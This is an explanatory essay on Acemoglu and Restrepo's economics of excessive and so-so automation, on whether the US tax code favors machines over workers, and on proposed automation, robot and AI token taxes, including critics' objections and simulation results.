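# Acemoglu and Restrepo on excessive automation, so-so technologies and the tax treatment of labor and capital

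## What is so-so automation, and when is there too much of it?

So-so automation displaces workers but saves little money. The machine does the work about as well and as cheaply as the person did, so somebody loses a job and hardly anyone gains. The term comes from a long debate among economists about American wages. Since around 1980, the wages of workers without a college degree have stagnated or fallen, while robots, machine tools and office software have taken over much of the work they used to do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, think mediocre machines deserve more concern than the impressive ones people usually worry about.

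In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out the framework behind this view and used it to estimate how automation had changed the demand for labor in the United States since the 1940s. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argued that the country automates too much because it taxes labor more heavily than machines. Showing that automation hurts workers is not enough to show that there is too much of it.

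### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, uses the example of a car: somebody has to design it, procure the parts, assemble them and weld them. A task is a unit of work that either labor or capital can do. Within one narrow task the authors take the two to be perfect substitutes, which is less odd than it sounds. A welding robot really does replace a welder at welding, though it replaces nobody at design. (Restrepo allows for exceptions, such as dealing with customers, where some people would rather talk to a human.)

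The simplest version has one kind of labor and a line of tasks, x, running from 0 to 1. An hour of labor produces ψℓ(x) units of task x and a unit of capital produces ψk(x). Line the tasks up so that the ratio ψℓ(x)/ψk(x) rises from left to right, which means that labor's comparative advantage grows along the line. If the wage is w and the rental price of a machine is R, a unit of task x costs w/ψℓ(x) with a worker and R/ψk(x) with a machine. A firm that wants the cheaper of the two uses the machine wherever

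ψℓ(x)/ψk(x) ≤ w/R.

The left side rises along the line, so there is a single cutoff, θ. Machines do every task below θ and people do every task above it. More expensive labor or cheaper machines raise θ. Sometimes firms stop short of the cutoff because the machines they need don't exist yet. A new invention then lets them automate a batch of tasks at once, and the savings on some of those tasks may be large.

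A rise in θ affects demand for labor in two opposite ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that workers did. It lowers the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labor in the remaining tasks when automation lowers costs and expands output. For example, a carmaker that welds more cheaply sells more cars and needs more people to design and sell them.

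Not all new technology moves θ. A faster robot that replaces an older robot displaces nobody, and in this model it raises wages. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, and the resulting demand for labor is called the reinstatement effect. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the examples of computer-assisted design and the programming and customer-service functions that came with recent technologies. New tasks raise the labor share, so an economy can automate for a century without that share collapsing if new tasks for people arrive fast enough.

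### Why small savings are worse for workers

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labor share. In an economy with output of 1,000 and a labor share of 60 percent, wages total 600. Firms then automate some tasks, and the labor share falls to 59 percent. If output grows by 0.2 percent, to 1,002, wages fall to about 591. If output grows by 5 percent, to 1,050, wages rise to about 620, and workers as a group are better off despite their smaller share. Total wages rise only if output exceeds 600 divided by 0.59, or about 1,017, which requires growth of more than roughly 1.7 percent.

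This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo see less danger to workers in "brilliant" automation than in the so-so kind. Both displace the same amount of labor, but brilliant automation saves more per task. Restrepo measures this saving as approximately the percentage gap between the task's cost with labor and its cost with the machine.

The saving has to be large to reach the break-even point. Suppose the tasks in the example made up 1 percent of all costs, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending, and the economy has the same workers and stock of capital as before. A machine that does those tasks 20 percent more cheaply then raises output by about 0.2 percent, and total wages fall. To raise output by the 1.7 percent needed to break even, the machine would have to do the tasks for less than a fifth of what the labor cost.

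The long-run effect can be less harsh than that arithmetic suggests. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that firms can obtain more machines at a constant price. Competition then passes the savings on, the suppliers of machines can keep none of them, and the average wage must rise, however modest the technology. So-so automation can still lower the wages of the workers whose tasks it took over. The claim that it hurts workers may therefore apply to all of them or only to those displaced, depending on how easily the supply of capital expands.

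In an interview with Sara Brown of MIT's business school, reported in *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Acemoglu gave self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus as examples of so-so automation. He described kiosks as slow and prone to getting stuck, with scanners that work badly. The store doesn't lose money on them, he said, but the gain is minimal and the cashiers are gone. Phone menus cut an airline's costs to some degree, but the service is poor. He also cited Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later admitted was a mistake.

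These cases have no measured savings behind them, and they don't all fit the model neatly. A self-checkout kiosk moves part of the cashier's work to the shopper, who does it unpaid, so the store's saving overstates the saving to society. The automation at Tesla's plant seems worse than so-so because it appears to have raised costs, and a firm in the model never installs a machine that does that. Acemoglu told Brown that such choices stem partly from hype and partly from long-term strategy, as when a company accepts poor results now to gather data and perfect the technology. He also thought that the kiosks might become really efficient in 10 or 15 years. A so-so technology can later become brilliant, which makes it harder to judge whether firms should have adopted the early version.

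### Displacement and reinstatement in the US since 1947

No statistical agency counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in them from industry accounts. They split growth in the total US wage bill into parts. The productivity effect comes from growth in output. Another part comes from spending that shifts between industries with high and low labor shares. A third comes from firms responding to changes in wages and machine prices while the division of tasks between labor and capital stays fixed. To calculate this third part, they assumed an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.8. They interpreted any remaining change in an industry's labor share as a change in the division of tasks.

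Acemoglu and Restrepo counted a fall in that remainder as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. To tell the two apart, they assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automates or adds new tasks, but not both.

By this estimate, displacement lowered labor demand by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two nearly canceled. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 percent. The shortfall of 0.35 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent of labor demand over three decades. Displacement sped up most in manufacturing. Productivity growth also slowed. The combination of more displacement and less extra output to make up for it looks like so-so automation, but this evidence is suggestive at best, because productivity growth can slow for reasons unrelated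 to the quality of the machines.

The method can overstate displacement because it counts anything else that lowers an industry's labor share, such as offshoring or a rise in firms' markups over cost, as displacement. The five-year assumption can have the opposite effect. If an industry automates some tasks and invents others in the same five years, the method records only the difference, so both rates may be too low. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their inferred shifts against outside indicators and found larger shifts against labor in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, which supports the direction of the estimates more than their size.

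Later work relies less on the remainder. For *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues measured automation and new tasks for 500 groups of US workers, sorted by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the US, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent. Ten percent more new tasks went with an 8.5 percent rise in relative wages and a 26 percent rise in hours. Markups explained much less of the pattern. Because a comparison between groups cannot detect a productivity effect that raises all their wages together, these figures show which groups lost ground but not whether everyone's wages would have been higher without the machines.

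Studies of individual firms have a similar limitation, though people often read them as good news. Firms that automate usually grow and hire more than their competitors. Restrepo points out that the task model predicts this, and that it doesn't show how automation affects employment in the whole economy, because an automating firm can take sales from rivals that then shrink.

### When is automation excessive?

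Even if a wave of so-so automation has lowered many people's wages, firms may not have automated too much. If wages and machine prices reflect the true cost to society of using labor and capital, a firm that replaces a worker with a slightly cheaper machine frees up slightly more resources than it uses. The worker may lose a lot, but other people together gain slightly more. That is a good reason to compensate the worker through transfers or training, but efficiency gives no reason to prevent the automation.

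Economists call the benchmark in this argument the first best, an economy in which every condition for an optimum holds. Real governments have to raise revenue, and taxes disturb prices, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a similar result still holds. Once a government has set its taxes on capital and labor as well as it can, it has no reason to interfere with firms' decisions to automate. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation excessive when it exceeds the level that would maximize social welfare under feasible policies. To show that automation is excessive, one has to identify a distortion, something that makes the price a firm pays differ from the cost to society.

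A tax code that favors machines would be one such distortion. Another can arise even with perfect taxes, because that proof assumes that labor-market frictions are the same in every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) drop this assumption in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Some jobs pay rents, meaning wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of bargaining or licensing rules, or because employers pay extra to keep people motivated. Suppose a worker could produce $20 an hour in another job but earns $27 in this one, and a machine can do the same work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by automating, but society loses $4, because it spends $24 on the machine to free up labor worth $20.

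The 35 percent premium in that example is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the US jobs where automation displaced workers. They calculate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that the targeting of high-rent jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of that gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent. This result assumes that the extra pay is a rent and not a reward for skill or danger, which they tried to control for. It also assumes that rents don't adjust when a machine becomes available. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the problem disappears where workers and employers bargain efficiently.

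Distortions in an economy often cannot be removed. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in a 1956 article, "The General Theory of Second Best", that if one condition for the optimum cannot hold, it is in general no longer desirable to satisfy the others, even where that is still possible. The second best is the best outcome available under the constraint, and reaching it may require deliberately breaking rules that would be right in an undistorted economy. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to baking a chocolate cake and finding that there is no chocolate. It is better to buy a cake or bake something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

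Lancaster's own illustration, which Gradoz reprints, was an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a regulated monopoly. Suppose the first monopoly is a railway and the second is a bus company. Under the usual rule, the regulator would set bus fares at marginal cost, the cost of carrying one more passenger. But the railway overcharges, so cheap buses would draw away passengers whom the trains could carry at a lower true cost. A bus fare somewhat above marginal cost would be more efficient.

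The theorem does not determine the direction of the correction. Lancaster had to work out that the bus fare should go up, and that answer depended on what the other two sectors were doing. Similarly, if something keeps employment too low and no government will fix it, the level of automation that firms choose is not necessarily the best one. Whether there should be less automation, and how much less, depends on the type and size of the distortion.

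## Does the US tax code favor machines over workers?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose that the US tax system creates a distortion by adding more to the cost of a worker than to the cost of a machine. A table of tax rates doesn't show these amounts directly, because several taxes and deductions can apply. Wages are subject to income and payroll taxes, while the return on a machine may be subject to corporate tax and then personal tax on dividends or interest, less any deductions the firm can claim. Their 2020 paper on the tax code combines these into one effective tax rate for labor and one for each kind of capital. An effective tax rate measures the gap that all taxes and deductions together create between what labor or capital yields to the firm and what its supplier keeps.

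### Building the two rates

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that labor is taxed at an effective rate of 25.5 percent. They start with the federal payroll tax of 15.3 percent and add about 10 percent for income tax, the average for people below the 95th percentile of earners, who hold most of the jobs at risk of automation. Employers also pay part of compensation as untaxed health insurance and pension contributions. Workers seem to value a dollar of these benefits at only about 65 cents, so the researchers count the other 35 cents as if it were a tax. People who find work also lose public support worth about 8 percent of average pay, and counting that loss raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

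These figures count the whole payroll tax as a loss to the worker. They are probably too high in that respect, because part of the tax goes toward a larger Social Security pension for the worker.

The effective tax rate on capital is the share of an investment's return, after wear and tear, that goes to tax. If investors want 4 percent after tax and a machine has to earn 5 percent to give them that, the rate is 20 percent. The rate depends heavily on depreciation rules. A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years, but bonus depreciation lets it deduct much or all of the cost in the first year.

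At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a firm that buys a $100 machine and deducts the full cost at once saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs it $79. The government later takes 21 percent of what the machine earns. The firm has put up 79 percent of the money and keeps 79 percent of the earnings, so it earns the same rate of return as it would with no corporate tax. If the firm borrowed the money, it can also deduct the interest. The effective tax rate is then negative, which makes it a subsidy, unless the lender pays at least as much tax on the interest as the firm saves by deducting it.

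For a corporation that raises the money from shareholders, the full formula is

1/(1−τk) = 1/(1−τe) × [ (r+δ)/r × (1−ατc)/(1−τc) − δ/r ],

where τc is the corporate tax rate, τe the shareholders' tax rate, r the return shareholders require before their own tax, and δ the rate at which the machine loses value. The term α is the present value of the deductions per dollar of cost. With immediate deduction α equals 1, the square bracket equals 1, and only the shareholders' tax remains.

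Acemoglu and colleagues calculated effective tax rates for corporations and for businesses whose owners pay the tax on profits themselves, under both debt and equity financing, and averaged them by their shares of investment. For the corporate rate they used the tax that corporations actually paid, 17.5 percent of profits in 2018. They found that the effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation, which Congress introduced as a stimulus measure in 2002 and later expanded, explains about half of the decline up to the 2010s.

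### The 2025 law

*How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) still gives 25.5 and 5 percent as today's rates, but they come from the 2020 paper, whose estimates end in 2018. Since then, bonus depreciation fell to 80 percent of the cost in 2023 and by another 20 points each year, and was due to disappear in 2027. The 2025 reconciliation act (the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) permanently restored it to 100 percent and extended the same treatment to factory buildings.

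Newer official estimates for capital are lower still. *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), defines the rate in the same way. It estimates that the 2025 law cuts the rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, on custom software from 13.3 to 1.8 percent, and on prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. Unincorporated businesses now receive a small subsidy on both equipment and software. The rate depends heavily on how the investment is financed. A companion report on the CRS model (2025) estimates 9.3 percent for corporate equipment financed by shareholders and minus 21.2 percent for equipment bought with debt. Brookings' *Do existing tax rules weaken OBBBA's pro-investment incentives?* warns that the full benefit "may prove elusive" for some large corporations because of other, overlapping tax rules.

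The labor figure is harder to update. Its income-tax data end in 2017, and Congress has cut income taxes since. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that the 2025 law reduced effective marginal tax rates on labor income. The rate is therefore probably somewhat below 25.5 percent today. But more than half of that figure comes from the payroll tax, which remains in place, so the gap between the tax rates on labor and machines is still wide and may be wider than in 2018.

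### When is a gap a bias?

A government might have good reason to tax labor more than capital. A tax discourages people from supplying what is taxed, and it does the most damage where they respond most. If savers withdrew their money in response to even a small tax while everybody kept working the same hours, it would make sense to raise nearly all revenue from wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive the best pair of rates for a government that has to raise a fixed amount:

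τk/(1−τk) = [μ/(1+μ)]/εk

τl/(1−τl) = [μ/(1+μ)]/εl − ρ/(1+μ)

Here εk and εl are the supply elasticities of capital and labor, the percentage change in the amount supplied when the after-tax return rises by one percent. The term μ is the social cost of raising a dollar of revenue, beyond the dollar itself. The labor-market wedge, ρ, is the gap between the hourly wage and the least a worker would accept for that hour, caused by frictions other than taxes, such as wage bargaining. The wedge holds employment too low, as a tax would, but raises no revenue, so the actual tax on labor should be lower to compensate. If ρ were zero and the two elasticities were equal, the two tax rates should be equal.

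The authors set εk at 0.65, based mainly on studies of how wealth responded to tax changes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia. They set εl at 0.7, based on studies of working hours, and ρ at 0.15, the middle of a range of estimates of how much people permanently lose in earnings when they lose a job. With these values, the optimal tax rates are 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor, so the US should tax machines more than workers, the reverse of what it did in the 2010s. If the optimal rates replaced those of the 2010s, firms would automate 4.1 percent fewer tasks, employment would be 4.02 percent higher, and labor's share of income would grow by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare, measured in consumption, would rise by only 0.38 percent, because the people who work more give up time they value. The employment gain comes partly from the lower tax on labor, so it is not an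 estimate of the jobs lost to excessive automation.

The estimates of the ideal tax rates are not robust. In the draft that Acemoglu and colleagues presented in March 2020, the ideal rates were 22 percent on capital and 9 percent on labor, and adopting them would raise employment by 6.5 percent. In the published version, the ideal labor tax is twice as high. The conclusion that the US overtaxes labor is the same in both versions.

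Checking whether the tax code favors capital is easier than calculating the optimal tax rates. In an optimal system, the taxes on labor and capital have the same μ, which is the cost to society, beyond the dollar itself, of raising an extra dollar of revenue. Otherwise the government could raise the same revenue at less cost by relying more on the tax with the lower μ. The paper doesn't report these figures, but solving its formulas for μ at the tax rates of the 2010s gives about 0.45 for labor and 0.08 for capital, or about 45 cents and 8 cents per extra dollar.

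The capital elasticity would have to exceed about 2.8 to reverse this result, or about 2.2 if there were no labor-market wedge. The labor tax rate matters less. With no wedge and capital taxed at 10 percent, labor would be overtaxed at any rate above roughly 9 percent, so counting less of Social Security contributions as a tax would hardly change the result. Capital tax cuts since then have raised the elasticity needed to reverse it. If labor's rate is still 25.5 percent, the elasticity would have to exceed about 5.9 with capital taxed at 5 percent, and about 9 at the 3.3 percent that CRS estimates for corporate equipment.

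### How elastic is capital?

Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago who discussed the paper at its presentation, thought an elasticity of 0.65 was far from the conventional wisdom. In his slides, *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”* (Zwick 2020), he cited estimates of 6 to 14 by Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro, derived from the first round of bonus depreciation. Robert Hall, another participant, recalled an argument that the elasticity is infinite. Hall said that wealthy people supply most capital, so the saving habits of a typical household don't matter. He suggested an optimal capital tax of around 10 percent, which implies that the rates of the 2010s were about right. Under the formulas, however, the optimal tax is zero if the elasticity is infinite, and 10 percent if it is about 2.8.

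Acemoglu replied that economists use infinite elasticity because it is a convenient benchmark, and that it requires very special assumptions about how people save. He added that a single firm can easily get more capital, but for the whole economy to get more, households have to save more. House and Shapiro attributed the large response they found to the tax break being temporary, which gives firms a reason to buy this year instead of next. Their estimate of 6 to 14 is therefore a poor guide to how saving responds to a permanent tax.

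The Danish study gives some support to Hall's point about the wealthy, but not enough to reverse the conclusion. Its estimate of the long-run elasticity for the very wealthy is 1.15 if capital earns 5 percent after tax and 1.9 if it earns 7 percent. Lawrence Katz, the other discussant, worried that capital flight could push the elasticity above 1. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that their estimates come from small, open economies and so should already include some capital flight. On present evidence the elasticity is probably below 2.8, but Acemoglu called this a noisy area of research, and none of the studies he and his coauthors rely on measures it directly for the United States as a whole.

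Zwick also objected that the model has frictions in the labor market but none in the capital market, although a whole field of finance studies why firms struggle to raise money. If such frictions keep investment too low, a low tax on capital partly makes up for them. When the authors set the capital wedge equal to the labor wedge in the published paper, the gains from reform shrank by about half. James Poterba suggested that new equipment may also deserve favorable tax treatment because it helps spread technology to other firms. He had no estimate of this benefit, and the formulas leave it out.

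Katz's objection about worker power concerns the wedge ρ. Unions and bargaining power have declined in the United States, so fewer workers now earn more than they could elsewhere. This makes ρ smaller, which raises the optimal tax on labor. Katz thought this change might have been large enough to offset the fall in capital taxes. If so, the bias may not have grown since 2000. The claim that a bias exists is safer, because the 2010s rates fail the test even with ρ at zero.

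### Is bonus depreciation only a matter of timing?

Bonus depreciation lets a firm deduct the cost of a machine sooner but doesn't change the total deduction. Zwick argued that the earlier deduction is worth little when interest rates are low, except to firms that are short of cash. He also suspected that Acemoglu and colleagues had measured bonus depreciation badly. They inferred the corporate tax rate from taxes paid, and a postponed tax bill looks like a tax cut in that year's data.

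This second criticism does not apply to the official estimates. CRS uses the statutory rate of 21 percent and discounts future deductions to present value, and the effective rates it estimates are still very low. The law is also permanent now, so the temporary nature of the older tax breaks is no longer a reason to doubt the figures.

Zwick has a point, however, about the size of the incentive. If the firm buying the $100 machine has to spread its deductions over time, so that they are worth $90 in today's money, it saves $18.90 in tax instead of $21. The machine's net cost rises from $79 to $81.10, or by 2.7 percent. For equipment that loses 15 percent of its value a year, with a required return of 4.4 percent, this increase amounts to an effective corporate-level tax of about 10 percent under the formula. The effective rate looks large because it compares a small sum with the machine's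 net return, which is also small because most of what a short-lived machine has to earn goes to replacing it.

A firm choosing between a worker and a machine compares the wage with the user cost of capital, which is the return needed to justify buying the machine, including enough to cover wear. CRS estimates that the 2025 law lowered this cost by 2.5 percent for corporate equipment and 1.7 percent for software. Those reductions are enough to change a firm's decision when the two options are nearly equal, as they are in so-so automation, but too small to make firms replace people in tasks that people clearly do better. Using a mid-range estimate of how investment responds, CRS expects the law's expensing provisions to raise business investment by 1.3 percent.

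### Do tax breaks for machines cause automation?

All of this concerns what taxes should be, which is a separate question from whether past tax breaks made firms automate. At the conference, Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was disappointed that the paper had so little direct evidence on the second question. He expected countries and industries with different relative taxes on labor and capital to have chosen different technologies.

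The best-known evidence comes from US counties, which benefit unequally from bonus depreciation because it helps some industries more than others. Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato (2020) compared counties at the 75th percentile of exposure with counties at the 25th. As Acemoglu and colleagues report, investment rose 3.3 percent more and employment 2 percent more in the more exposed counties, and wages did not change. Ohrn also found that employment held steady or increased under similar state tax breaks. Zwick read these results as a sign that cheaper capital may, on balance, increase demand for labor.

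According to Zwick, Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax breaks employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. This is closer to what the automation argument predicts, but Zwick thought it would take more empirical work to show that these incentives promote automation.

Rising employment is consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' model, so a study of jobs alone cannot distinguish their view from a more optimistic one. When they simulate the cut in the capital tax from 20 to 10 percent, firms automate more tasks, but employment rises by 1 percent because cheaper capital expands output. The labor share falls from 56.3 to 56.0 percent.

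Even if the model is right, taxes were a minor cause of the decline in the labor share. In the simulation, cutting the capital tax from 20 to 5 percent lowers the labor share by less than half a percentage point. The actual share in American private business outside farming fell by seven points between 1980 and 2017. Zwick thought the evidence for trade and offshoring as causes was much stronger, and pointed out that bonus depreciation may discourage offshoring by rewarding investment at home.

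Europe offers a rough comparison. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016, mainly to see how automation affected tax revenue. They also checked whether tax changes had encouraged excessive automation and found no evidence of it. Tax rates on labor and capital had stayed roughly constant in most of the countries over the previous decade, which shows that robots and computers can spread widely without a growing tax advantage. But a constant gap could still favor machines, and the study can't show how firms would respond if the rates changed. They also found that, before 2008, the spread of information technology shifted the tax burden from capital toward labor. A simple correlation between high labor taxes and automation could therefore arise because automation changed the taxes.

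## If the tax bias cannot be removed, should automation itself be slowed?

If the US taxes labor too heavily and machines too lightly, the best remedy, according to Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, is to change both rates. Firms would then automate by the right amount, in line with a 1971 result on optimal taxes by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. But payroll taxes finance Social Security, owners of capital have political influence, and capital can leave the country, so the government may be unable to make the full correction. In that case, the three economists conclude, it should hold automation below the level firms choose.

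### The argument from the marginal task

In a simple example, a worker costs the firm 100 to do a task and a machine costs 99. The effective tax rate on labor is 25.5 percent, so the worker keeps 74.5. With a labor-market wedge of 15 percent, the worker would do the job for 15 percent less than that, about 63, rather than not work at all. The remaining 37 goes to the government and the worker, so it is not a cost to society. Almost all of the machine's price is a cost to society, because tax makes up only a few percent of what a machine has to earn. The firm saves 1 by switching to the machine, while society spends well over 90 to free up time worth about 63.

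The loss is that large only if the worker stays out of work. If she moves to another job that also pays 100, society gains the small saving. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* makes this point about self-checkout, objecting that the argument ignores the other productive work cashiers could do. The criticism is fair to the example but not to the model, where displaced workers do move to other tasks. This lowers wages in those tasks, and some people then decide that work isn't worth it. In one of the simulations below, the tasks that return from machines to people employ about 3.3 percent of workers, while total employment rises by 1.6 percent. So about half of those workers would have been working elsewhere anyway, and the typical loss per automated job is much smaller than in the example.

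Slowing automation is worthwhile only in small amounts, because the cost rises faster than the benefit. Blocking the automation of the task that would save a firm the least costs almost nothing, since the firm was nearly indifferent, but each further task means giving up a larger saving. If the savings rise evenly from task to task, blocking every task that would save up to 2 percent gives up 1 percent on average. Blocking every task that would save up to 10 percent affects five times as many tasks and gives up 5 percent on average, so the total cost is 25 times as high. The benefit grows only in rough proportion to the number of jobs restored.

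All this assumes that firms keep automating until automating another task would save them nothing, so that the last task they automate is a so-so one. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their result can fail where firms stop earlier because suitable machines aren't available.

### What an automation tax would do

They propose an automation tax, an extra tax on capital used only in tasks where labor still has a comparative advantage. At a rate of 10.15 percent, a firm would automate a task only if that cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. A welding robot that halves the cost of welding would not be taxed, and a checkout machine that saves 3 percent would not be worth installing. If the tax worked perfectly, it would raise no revenue, because firms would leave the taxed tasks to people.

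A tax on automation is different from a higher tax on all robots or all capital. Cheaper capital helps workers when it is used for tasks that machines already do, and harms them only when it leads machines to take over new ones. So if the labor tax cannot fall, the best policy may be to tax automation while cutting the general tax on capital, even though that tax is already too low by the standard of the previous section. In some cases it may even be best to subsidize capital. This is a case of the second-best theorem, since the ideal capital tax is ideal only when the labor tax is also ideal.

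Part of this result comes from the model's assumption that the government needs a fixed amount of revenue. An automation tax puts more people in work, and the labor tax they pay gives the government more than it needs. Because the labor tax rate cannot change, the government uses the surplus to cut the capital tax. A real government might prefer to spend the surplus on something else.

Acemoglu and colleagues simulated three constrained policies, starting from the tax rates of the 2010s, which were 10 percent on capital and 25.5 percent on labor. The last row of the table gives the optimal taxes for comparison.

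| Policy | Capital tax | Labor tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labor share | Net output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax alone | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | −0.10% | +0.09% |
| With a change in the capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.90% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.16% | +0.14% |
| With a change in the labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.20% | +0.18% |
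| Optimal taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | none | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.44% | +0.38% |

The automation tax alone achieves about a quarter of the employment and welfare gains of the optimal taxes. It raises the labor share far more, because it gives tasks back to people directly. Output hardly changes, as the argument about the marginal task implies.

The welfare gain of 0.09 percent is 9 cents for every $100 of consumption. This somewhat understates the benefit because it excludes the value of the extra revenue, which is 1.41 percent of what the government collects. The other two policies return this money as tax cuts, and their gains are still below 0.2 percent. The model omits the costs of administering and avoiding the tax, and fairly modest ones could cancel the benefit.

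### The cost of a job

In the simulation, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1 percent, at a cost of $162,851 in lost revenue per job. A payroll tax cut with the same total cost would have lowered the effective tax rate on labor to 21.09 percent and raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job. It would also have raised output by 2.83 percent instead of 2.38 percent.

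Most of the difference comes from people in the model working more when a lower tax on labor makes work pay better, rather than from excessive automation. The payroll tax cut reduces automation only slightly. Its advantage depends mainly on the assumed supply elasticities, and it would shrink if capital responds as strongly as Zwick and Hall believe.

A third simulation comes closer to isolating automation. It spends the same revenue on a larger capital tax cut, to 8.58 percent, and adds an automation tax of 11.42 percent. Employment then rises by 2.43 percent, at a cost of $67,316 per job. Cheaper capital creates more than twice as many jobs per dollar here because firms can no longer use it to automate marginal tasks. All of these figures are simulated, so they are only as reliable as the model.

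### Could anyone collect it?

An invoice for software doesn't show which tasks the software will do or what it would cost to have workers do them. In comments published with the paper, Lawrence Katz pointed out that the US tax system can distinguish buildings from equipment and software, and short-lived assets from long-lived ones, but that these categories are a poor guide to the tasks an asset will perform. Even within software, some products help workers and others replace them. He considered tying a firm's capital tax to whether it keeps its staff, but many other things affect hiring, so this could create new distortions. Katz preferred to subsidize the wages or training of workers at risk of displacement.

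An automation tax would also give firms a strong reason to relabel what they buy. Zwick said this had already happened with bonus depreciation, a much simpler policy. "Cost segregation" consultants advise companies on reclassifying parts of a new building as shorter-lived assets that qualify for the deduction. These consultants have their own professional society, with a code of ethics. Zwick was unsure what an automation tax would do for workers but confident that it would create plenty of work for accountants.

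An automation tax could also reduce the employment it is meant to protect in industries that face foreign competition. Katz cited a French study by Philippe Aghion and others, which found that automation increased employment in these industries, even for less-skilled workers, but not in other industries. A French factory that automates may take sales from a factory abroad, so the jobs it gains are not simply jobs lost elsewhere in France. This objection is weak for supermarket checkouts, which have no foreign rivals, and stronger for factories and call centers.

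Katz also doubted that officials could recognize so-so automation in advance. Self-driving trucks may save little over trucks with drivers while displacing many drivers. If they later led to new highways and much cheaper transport, they could open distant markets to producers of perishable food and create jobs in logistics and local delivery. A tax on the early trucks might prevent these gains. But one can tell a similar story about almost any mediocre machine, and many never get much better.

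The proposals of 2026 mostly tax something easier to count, which avoids the problem of identifying tasks. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates also wants to tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text or other data in which AI companies measure the use of their models. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed a token tax that would start low and rise gradually, to offset the Social Security contributions that firms pay for workers but not for AI. He acknowledged that payments to foreign providers would be harder to track.

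A token tax is a less targeted version of what Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind. It would apply equally to AI that replaces a call-center worker and AI that helps a nurse practitioner diagnose more illnesses, which is one of Rajan's own examples of a benefit to workers. The MIT Stone Center mentions other proposals, which would tax AI developers or the companies that replace workers with AI. A tax on developers would also fail to distinguish between these uses, and a tax on replacing workers would require the judgment about staffing that Katz thought so hard to make.

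Acemoglu accepted that the practical side of an automation tax needed rethinking. He said that if the tax proved impractical, reducing the excessive subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes would still improve welfare. This answer is sensible, but it gives up much of the second-best argument. A government that can move both rates toward their optimal levels has less need of an automation tax. The tax was meant for a government that cannot make those changes, and such a government may be unable to administer it.

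### Other reasons to tax automation

Several economists have made a case for a robot tax on other grounds, so their models shouldn't be taken as support for the claim about the tax code. Acemoglu and colleagues treat all workers as alike and aim to raise employment. Much of the other research, including work by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, bases the case for such a tax on reducing inequality.

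Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that cheaper automation could raise income inequality enormously under the current US tax system. A robot tax and a more progressive income tax would reduce inequality, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. An income tax redesigned from scratch would reduce it with a smaller loss. If the government kept the current system and added an equal payment to everyone, it should tax robots as long as automation was only partial, because the tax supports the wages of people who still do routine work. Once machines do all of that work, the tax makes production less efficient and helps nobody. In a 2020 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues find that robots should be taxed while the current generations of routine workers are still working, to protect people who trained for jobs that are disappearing.

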